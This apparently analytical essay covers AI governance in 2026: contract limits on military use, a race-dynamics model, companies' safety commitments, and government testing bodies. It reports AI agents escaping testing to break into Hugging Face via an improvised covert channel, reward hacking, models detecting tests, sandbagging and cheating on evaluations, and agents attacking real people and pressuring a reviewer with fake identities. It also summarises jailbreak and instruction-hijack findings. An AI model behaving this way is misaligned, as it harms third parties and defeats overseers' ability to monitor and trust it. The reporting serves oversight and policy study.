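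Lin found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. The company couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. OpenAI runs its own filters, which could in principle stop a forbidden request, so it may have had a better chance of noticing a breach, though Anthropic's rule was clearer. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI had just taken Anthropic's customer.

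### Restraining both sides

A company and a government can agree on contract limits quickly and word them precisely. The limits also restrain the company, since a supplier that has listed the uses it refuses can't easily add another in the middle of an operation. But Anthropic couldn't detect a breach, and the officials who could were the ones who might commit it. The Pentagon's inspector general, who investigates misconduct inside the department and reports to Congress, could hold the usage logs and check a sample. The results would still be kept secret from the public, but a president would find it harder to hide a pattern of abuse from an official with a legal duty to report it.

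Published use policies let outsiders notice when a limit disappears. If developers also had to list everything they train a model to refuse, and give notice before a new version changes the list, that would address the government's fear of hidden restrictions. The military could then keep the old version in service while it tested the new one. An enemy could learn something about how to confuse a military model from a public list of what it refuses, but giving the list confidentially to Congress and the Pentagon's testers would avoid most of that problem.

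Legislators can set limits that contract negotiators can't trade away, and they can question officials under oath. So far they have made little use of their powers. One of the two supply-chain laws requires the Pentagon to tell congressional committees which milder measures it considered and why they wouldn't work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that discussed no milder measures, and Congress didn't ask for more. The new Congress could ask in January, but Trump could veto any law that limits his use of the military.

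Courts can order both sides to comply, and in Lin's case they acted within a month. But judges defer to officials on national security, and citizens under secret surveillance rarely know enough to sue. The party that could sue in this dispute was a large company with money for lawyers and a commercial reason to fight, while a smaller contractor would probably have signed.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This is good protection against secret loyalties. If a system acts only when models from three developers agree, and a plotter has a 10% chance of corrupting each model, the chance of corrupting all three is 0.1%, provided the three chances are independent. But having several suppliers weakens limits on use, because the government needs only one of them to agree. If five developers each have an independent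 70% chance of refusing some kind of surveillance, the chance that all five refuse is only 17%. Hegseth made the same point to Amodei when he mentioned the other vendors. Limits on use therefore need a law or an industry-wide standard.

Dividing power among agencies works only if the agencies are independent of each other. In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls in a way that the police could unlock. Two agencies would each hold half of every key, so that neither could listen in alone. But both were in the executive branch and answered to the president. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that divided control of AI likewise helps only if no single coalition can block every route to recovery. Three models from three developers would fail that test if one official could shut them all off.

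The paper draws on political scientist Erica De Bruin's study of governments that set up rival armed forces to guard against coups. She found that rival forces make a coup more likely to fail, but that creating a new force can provoke an attempt. A military leader who expected to lose control of an AI system to another agency could react in a similar way. Dividing control is therefore safer before anyone depends on having all of it.

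The agencies that test models are not yet separate enough from those that buy them for the military. Under Pentagon rules, the under secretary for intelligence should assess a supply-chain risk. Michael did it instead, while he was still negotiating Anthropic's contract. The head of the NSA decides which models the June order covers, but the NSA is part of the Pentagon and uses such models. The US testing centre is outside the Pentagon and better placed to judge, though it answers to the same president.

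### Evidence that limits hold

Anthropic kept to its limits when breaking them would have saved it a great deal of money. That is good evidence about Anthropic in early 2026, but weak evidence that the limits protect anyone, because the Pentagon could use another supplier's model for the work that Anthropic refused.

An inspector could help settle that by publishing how many uses of military AI it checked and how many broke the rules. A report of no breaches would be informative only if the inspector had checked a fair sample. Contract renewals would also provide evidence, especially after a new secretary takes office or a new war begins. If OpenAI's limits survive a change in Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, they are stronger than they now appear. Henderson's warning will have come true if the appeals ruling stands and new contracts stop mentioning surveillance.

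Testers could also look for failures in advance by giving models realistic but fake unlawful orders, apparently from senior officials and with an urgent excuse, and measuring how often the models obey. These tests would show whether a model could replace an officer who refuses such orders, though they would reveal little about how officials behave.

Courts find it hardest to limit the government during a war. In 1944 the US Supreme Court accepted the army's claim that it had to remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Nearly forty years later a federal judge found that the government had withheld reports contradicting that claim. The appeals court that refused to help Anthropic in April 2026 also cited an active conflict. Judge Lin was less deferential, but she had read the Pentagon's memo and related emails, and they didn't match what the government was telling her. Judges who can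 demand such records have some chance of enforcing a limit when officials most want to break it.

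## Do companies keep safety promises when profit and rivals pull the other way?

Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits for the Pentagon shows that a company can keep a promise even when it loses a lot by doing so. Voluntary cooperation leaves the final decision on release to the developer, so the case for it depends on companies normally behaving this way. If developers usually act on bad safety findings even when that means losing money or a lead over rivals, compulsory rules would add delay but little safety.

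How much a company gives up to keep each promise matters when judging its record. Publishing test results takes some staff time, whereas a company that halts a training run while rivals continue could lose its place at the frontier. A company that has kept many easy promises may still break the first one that requires a large sacrifice.

### A race that rewards carelessness

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to work out how much safety competing developers would give up for speed. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and each team picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins.

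The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the hostility between teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster.

In an example with two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both have chosen the same safety level *s*, and one considers lowering its own by 0.01. This would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point, and winning is worth *s*, so it would gain 0.01*s*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds a one-point risk of disaster, so it would lose 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss as long as *s* is above 0.5, so both teams keep cutting safety until *s* falls to 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team has a 25%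 chance of winning without a disaster, compared with 50% if both had stayed at total safety.

With *n* teams that know nothing about capability, safety settles at µ/(*en*), capped at 1. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ = 1, using the paper's formulas.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
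| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more rivals or more hostility between teams raises the risk. A higher µ lowers it, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on precautions. When µ is high and each team knows only its own capability, more rivals can lower the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

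In the model, knowing teams' capabilities surprisingly makes the race more dangerous, because a team that discovers it is weak knows it can win only by cutting safety. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, that level is 0.2, because greater caution would tempt the second team to cut corners and overtake the leader. Real developers are close to this situation, since public benchmarks rank their models within days of release. However, sharing safety methods doesn't have the same effect in the model.

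The model assumes a single race with one winner and leaves out courts, customers and regulators. Real developers race again every few months and can lose business after an accident. They can also agree to be less hostile to each other. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that got close to human-level AI first. The model shows why a sensible company might cut safety, but finding out whether companies do so requires looking at their conduct.

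### Sixteen companies and their 2023 promises

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models, share information about risks, protect model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept these promises.

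Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 to check what it had done. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, no other company got above 53%, and Apple came last with 13%.

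Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who find flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they gave the government non-public information about risks. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority; OpenAI, which had the highest overall score, did not.

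Companies did best on the promises that were easy to keep. They averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but many passed automatically because they made neither. All sixteen described what their models can do. The researchers attributed this to market forces, since companies want customers to know.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Companies may have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private, so the 17% probably understates how well they protect their model weights. A score can also be too generous, because the researchers gave a point for a documented step even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. They also couldn't tell whether a company had changed its behaviour because of the promise. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and require companies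 to report on it, for example after six months.

The most comparable later assessment is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI. The index uses its own criteria, so its grades can't show whether companies got better at keeping the 2023 promises. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep very powerful AI under control.

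Individual cases show more clearly what companies do when a safety promise conflicts with their commercial interests. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. It dissolved the team the following May, and people familiar with the work told reporters that the team had never received that much. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking a commitment it had made at a summit in Seoul. Google had labelled that first version experimental. Developers compete over computing power and release dates, so these lapses are better evidence of how competition affects safety promises than a missing web page about security is.

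### Frameworks that companies can rewrite

Most leading developers also publish a safety framework, which names dangerous abilities and sets out what the company will do when a model acquires them. Anthropic (2023) released one of the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Early versions committed the company to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced its safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise. TIME reported that under the new version, the company would delay development only if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that stopping alone while competitors raced ahead would help nobody. In the race model, too, a leader can take more precautions than a follower.

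The same rewrite tightened other duties. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, which METR has reviewed, and a roadmap of dated goals. One goal, recorded in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), was to develop an internal method for finding ways round its chemical and biological safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who look for such gaps in return for rewards. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic reports that it finished on 6 October. Outsiders can at least check the date, though Anthropic judged the result itself. Keeping this promise didn't require the company to hold back a product.

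Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop novel biological or chemical weapons. It also lists changes to the rules on redactions and on how the company reviews the reports. METR thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. A revised threshold can be stricter or clearer, and a company that learns more about a danger should revise its threshold. But when a developer can change a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders can seldom prove that the developer broke a promise.

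Other developers had already made their promises depend on rivals. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones, provided that it announced the change and kept its own protections stronger. Google said in its February 2025 framework that its adherence might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. These clauses are at least candid, and a conditional promise that a company means to keep is better than an absolute one that it will drop under pressure. But they make each company's safety depend on the least careful of its serious competitors.

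### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed senior executives to say the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, no extra security followed. The New York Times saw the messages, and its report appears in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

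*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, which describes further warning signs. Around the end of May, an internal team saw agents going online without permission and passing messages through a channel they had improvised. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same channel, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. In July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring.

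In its report, OpenAI said the agents were trying to complete the security tests it had set them. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round obstacles in unintended ways. The company wrote that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI did keep one promise about the incident. In July, when other executives were pressing it for details, it called the break-in "unprecedented" and promised to publish a technical report after a review with outside advisers (Fortune, 2026). It published the report about a month later. It also let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine internal records.

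OpenAI disputes that it neglects warnings. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but needs to improve faster. He added that it had slowed some research and was changing how it tests models. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the Times investigation, reports his reply in the most detail.

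The emails are the best evidence that a release schedule outweighed a safety warning at least once, but they don't prove that the schedule caused the break-in. The staff on call, not the executives, let the June test continue, and nobody has shown that those staff had a deadline in mind. Better monitoring might also have missed behaviour that the company didn't yet understand. But the agents got out during testing, which is when staff had asked for closer monitoring.

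David Robinson, who helped write OpenAI's risk framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model releases, resigned and explained why in *The Atlantic* in October. He wrote that the company rushed from one launch to the next without the care he thought necessary, according to *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026), a report on his essay in the Chinese newspaper 新京报.

Around the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the break-in. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three allege that the company punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders. One, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact and says managers told him he lost his job over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI says all three broke rules on sensitive information more than once, and that it doesn't fire people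 for raising concerns.

Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without the personnel records. The researchers feared that OpenAI would cut off METR, but it signed an agreement with METR five weeks later. They also feared that colleagues would now keep quiet. That is harder to check and may matter more, since OpenAI's executives had an early warning only because two employees were willing to write one down.

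Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. Anthropic deserves credit for looking, but it had missed these cases until a competitor's embarrassing disclosure prompted the search.

### "Dario is right"

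More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. In September the heads of the companies said much the same. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman backed him. Elon Musk then wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details still needed work.

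They also said that none of them could slow down alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues explain that a company that pauses could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and the world would be no safer if the others carried on. Amodei thinks there is a limit to what even a joint slowdown could do, because democracies feel they must stay ahead of China and a far-reaching global agreement is unlikely.

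With these statements, the companies' leaders in effect admit that competition makes them move faster than they think wise. The same pressure leads both teams in the race model to a safety level neither wanted. This is a reason not to rely on each company's separate promises. Saying that nobody can stop alone also gives a chief executive an excuse to continue. A fair test is whether a company takes the steps that don't depend on rivals. For example, it could publish the name of the person who can halt a training run, which would reveal no technical secrets and slow nothing down.

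By November, Amodei was asking for legislation. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. His company's draft of such a law had already leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the draft wasn't clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law.

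### Boards built to resist profit

OpenAI and Anthropic have unusual legal structures that should make it easier for directors to put safety ahead of profit. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise money and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. In October 2025 it dropped the caps and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

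OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control. It gave up that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and then made them several commitments. On safety and security, directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns. The nonprofit's safety committee can order extra safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making major changes to this arrangement.

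On paper, the Foundation's committee can therefore halt a release, which no US agency has the power to do, and two state officials can go to court if the company ignores its commitments. The committee would still have to learn of a danger in time, and OpenAI's agents broke out during testing, before there was a release to halt.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares, can elect a majority of the board. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In its first Public Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) assesses itself against its charter, and the trust contributes a commentary. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has a unique structure and a relatively strong safety culture, but still considers that culture inadequate.

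The public can't directly enforce either company's stated purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, and most large shareholders bought their shares to make money.

Frontier AI companies have a great deal of money at stake. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* reports, from the company's securities filing of 2 November, that revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth had slowed from about 144% to about 47%, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million. It also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic can pay only if it keeps growing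 fast.

If holding back a new model cut the next quarter's growth from 47% to 20%, revenue would be $20.4 billion instead of $25 billion. The lost $4.6 billion is 4,600 times the largest fine for one violation of California's law. Spending commitments add to the pressure, because the company must pay for most of the computing whether or not it trains a new model. It could use the spare capacity for safety research or existing customers, but neither is likely to bring in as much as a better model.

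Trustees and directors don't have to give in to the pressure these sums create. But OpenAI removed its profit caps when it needed more capital, and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. A published case in which OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trustees overruled management on safety, at a real cost to the company, would be stronger evidence that safety promises hold than any description of their powers.

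### When companies held back

Developers held models back in 2026. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to its early-access partners. In August, OpenAI delayed its Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices. On 28 September, it said it wouldn't release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

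These decisions are evidence for voluntary cooperation, since no law required them. OpenAI's decision is more impressive in one respect, because the company wasn't clearly ahead of its rivals. But it came the day before the White House accord, after subpoenas, lawsuits and a summer of bad publicity. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported the decision in the context of a wider push to slow down. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later.

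Anthropic paused less than two weeks after the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked its Claude Fable 5.2 first among public models. A leader can wait for a while without losing many customers. The pause also fits the condition in Anthropic's February policy. A harder test would be whether Anthropic still waited after OpenAI or Google released a clearly better model.

Both companies held back releases but kept developing models. A developer that keeps a model to itself loses sales, but it can still use the model to write code and help train the next one. It doesn't necessarily fall behind its rivals, and the dangers inside the company remain. OpenAI says it has also slowed some research, which would set it back more, but outsiders have no figures to check by how much.

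### The record that would settle it

A useful record would start with promises that have a clear trigger, such as a test score above which the company won't release a model. Someone outside the company would judge whether a model had met the trigger. The record would then cover what the company did and what it gave up, including cases where it released the model anyway. At present, developers announce the models they hold back, but the warnings they override become public only through leaks, if at all, so counting only the announced cases makes any company look careful.

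Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies record who challenged a decision, and what they said, before anyone acts on the decision. A supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary without the challenger's name. The researchers think the number of decisions changed after a challenge is the most revealing figure, because a company with working controls should seldom need an emergency stop. At OpenAI, such a record would have included the two employees' emails and the executives' reply months before a newspaper found them.

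Some safety promises will soon be tested. By the end of December, the signatories of the White House accord should have hired their outside auditors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised a policy on the pace of development by that date. Meeting the deadline will be easy, but the policy will be informative if it names a condition under which Anthropic will slow down whatever its rivals do, because the company gave up a promise of that kind in February.

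Even a perfect record would take years to become convincing. Suppose a company has kept all ten of the promises that were expensive to keep. A company that breaks one such promise in ten would still have a 35% chance of keeping ten in a row, and that chance would fall below 5% only at 29 in a row. Developers face perhaps a few such decisions a year, and both the models and the money at stake keep growing. A regulator starting work now would have no longer a record than the companies have.

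## Can a government body judge a dangerous model well and in time?

If companies' promises aren't enough, someone else has to decide which models are too dangerous to release. Licensing, compulsory testing and state ownership all depend on a public body being able to do this. A licensing agency that can't tell dangerous models from safe ones will approve some dangerous models and delay useful ones, and a government would need the same skill to run its own AI laboratory. Many people who prefer voluntary cooperation or private inspectors doubt that governments have this skill. Supporters of binding rules tend to reply that governments could acquire it if they paid for it.

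A tester can misjudge the risk somewhat and still give the right advice. In the invented example from the first section, staged release is best for society when the chance of catastrophe is between 0.22% and 3%. If the true chance is 1%, a tester who estimates 0.25% still correctly recommends staged release. A tester who estimates 0.1% recommends full release, which leaves society 100 worse off than withholding the model.

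### Two testers and their records

Most of the public evidence from government testing comes from the US testing centre and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which launched in November 2023. The latest public total for the US centre, which NIST gave in May 2026, is more than 40 evaluations. UK AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says*. These totals don't show which body has done more testing, because one model can go through several evaluations.

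The two bodies differ far more in funding. The US centre's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to a November Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre has also struggled to keep a director. One lost the job within days of starting in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. The British institute had about two dozen researchers in early 2024, according to UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, and has since grown to more than 100 technical staff.

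| | US testing centre | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Part of | Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About $80 million |
| Latest public total | More than 40 evaluations (May 2026) | More than 30 models (December 2025) |
| Special access | Models with reduced or no safeguards; classified facilities | Models with misuse filters switched off; some companies' internal monitoring systems |
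| Publishes findings | Largely stopped in mid-2026 | Regularly |
| Can stop a release | No | No |

UK AISI's first trends report drew on two years of tests, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Computer Weekly reported that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from under 10% roughly two years earlier. The testers also looked for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to answer almost any forbidden request. Finding one took minutes on earlier models and several hours on later ones, but the testers still got past the safeguards of every system.

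The US centre also used to publish its findings, including a report on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, until officials told it to stop. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials and that the centre is expected to keep testing for the government. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), arguing that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

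The centre's partners still publish some of its work. In July, UK AISI published an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, that it had carried out jointly with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks that it produced in partnership with the centre. Meta, a developer whose models the centre may one day test, owns almost half of Scale, which helps to write the tests.

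### Findings that led to a fix

The best-documented successes date from 2025. That September, OpenAI reported that the US centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. The testers combined these with a trick that hijacks the model's instructions, and could then take over a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic reported the same month that government testers had found a general way round its safeguards against biological misuse, and that it had redesigned part of them in response.

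In both cases outsiders found something the company had missed. But the centre found the ChatGPT Agent flaws after the product was public, and neither fix required a company to hold back a release. The companies also chose which cases to make public.

A later case is harder to interpret. On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software that other people rely on, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI announced the same day that it wouldn't release the next version, but the timing alone doesn't show that the finding influenced the decision.

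### Thirty days

The June order's window of up to 30 days is long enough to run existing tests, but seldom long enough to design a new test for behaviour nobody expected. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic took eleven weeks, though it was a different kind of study.

A tester also has to examine more than one model. Suppose each of the five developers with testing agreements produces a new model every two months. The US centre would receive 30 models a year and would always have two or three under review. Even if it spent its whole budget on them, it would have about $330,000 per model, compared with about $2.7 million for UK AISI.

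An underfunded tester will tend to judge models safer than they are, because an AI agent may succeed at a hard task only after a long and costly run. UK AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" and that policymakers who rely on cheaper ones risk underestimating a model, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

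Testers can keep working after release, as both bodies do. If the model runs on the developer's servers, a late finding is still useful because the developer can add a filter or withdraw the model. It helps little if people have already downloaded the weights.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is informative only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. UK AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed test environment and tried to hide where the agent was running. The agent still worked out who was operating it, the institute's name and some of its recent research.

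A good test result is hard to trust if the model can detect that it is being tested. UK AISI tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research, and neither did so spontaneously. The institute couldn't rule out that they behaved well because they had detected the test. Mythos Preview was also about twice as likely as the older Opus 4.6 to continue sabotage already under way.

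A model could hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI studied this with a game in which one team trained some models to underperform and another tried to identify them using ten detection methods. The second team couldn't reliably tell which models were sandbagging. Cheating can instead inflate results, because a model that finds the answer by a shortcut gets credit for a skill it may lack. In July the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

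Testers can greatly underestimate how often a model misbehaves if it recognises their tests. If a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary tasks but never in tests it recognises, and it recognises nine tests in ten, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of their tests, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind won't help, because the model will recognise about as many of those. Testers would need tasks that closely copy real work, or a way to measure how often the model recognises a test and correct for it.

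### Abilities that a test misses

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that when a model completes a dangerous task, testers know it can do at least that much, but when it fails, they know only that it failed under those conditions. A model that succeeds 3% of the time would still fail 100 attempts in a row about one time in twenty, so testers who see 100 straight failures can't confidently rule out a 3% success rate. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts with such a model could expect about 30 successes.

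As models improve, old danger thresholds also become misleading. According to UK AISI, the length of cyber tasks that models can finish alone has been doubling every few months, and the pace has increased. If the length doubles every four months, models can handle tasks eight times as long after a year. A threshold that officials revise once a year could easily be out of date before the next revision.

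Testers can predict a steady trend but not a sudden jump, and whether they notice a jump depends on what they measure. When UK AISI examined Mythos Preview in the spring, it found continued improvement on puzzle-like exercises and a significant improvement in simulations where the model had to carry out a multi-step attack. A tester who used only the puzzles would have missed the more important change.

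### Models at work before release

The June order's testing period begins only when a developer is preparing to give a model to outsiders. Even an excellent test at that point comes too late to prevent harm that agents do during development, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

UK AISI has started to work on this gap. One of its teams attacks the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their own agents, to see what those systems miss. In October, it also set out the technical practices that it thinks developers need most urgently. However, the institute can test monitoring systems only while companies give it access, and companies can ignore the practices it sets out.

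### The July 2026 test incident

Testing a powerful model can itself cause harm. In July 2026, UK AISI tested agents on a cybersecurity challenge, using seven models in 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' misuse filters and allowed internet access to see what a capable attacker could do with the models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) recounts that in ten of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

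In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. The institute has found no resulting harm but wrote that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

The behaviour began on 25 July, and the institute's general security monitoring picked it up on 28 July. Staff stopped the runs within an hour. They had no real-time monitoring designed for this evaluation. The institute conceded that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and hadn't reconsidered soon enough as models improved. A setup error also made some agents believe that they couldn't solve the challenge without going outside it, although others misbehaved without that belief.

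Private testers have had similar accidents. The four earlier incidents that Anthropic disclosed all happened in tests built by one outside partner, which had connected the models to the internet by mistake. Requiring each model to go to more testers also puts unfiltered copies in more places. If ten testers each had a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one such accident would be almost 10%. Cutting off internet access lowers that risk but makes the test less realistic, since a real attacker can download tools. UK AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access and is adding live monitoring.

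The institute was open about its mistake. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) covered it on 6 August, and the institute said it would ask METR for an independent review. In an October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the institute replayed the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, uninvolved person didn't make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so they may be safer or just better at recognising tests.

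### Who the testers answer to

A tester's bad news can embarrass the government or a company it wants to promote. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the Trump administration planned to move three of the US centre's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

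The stated reason, from a White House official, is that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. According to the same account, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre six months earlier. ABC News reported that the White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre and instead pointed to Trump's Super Intelligence Force and to a report on risks that he has commissioned from his science advisers. Some observers think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics fear that officials could alter or soften its findings to please the industry.

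No altered finding has come to light, but outsiders would struggle to spot one while the centre's reports stay unpublished. The worry is more serious because Cairncross was among the officials who ordered the halt to publication. His office also declined to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents about the testing framework, despite a September agreement that followed a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

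Congress has had little success either. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained in October that the Commerce Department hadn't formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Her complaint covers the whole department without singling out the testing centre. When her party takes control of the House in January, the committee will be able to back its requests with subpoenas.

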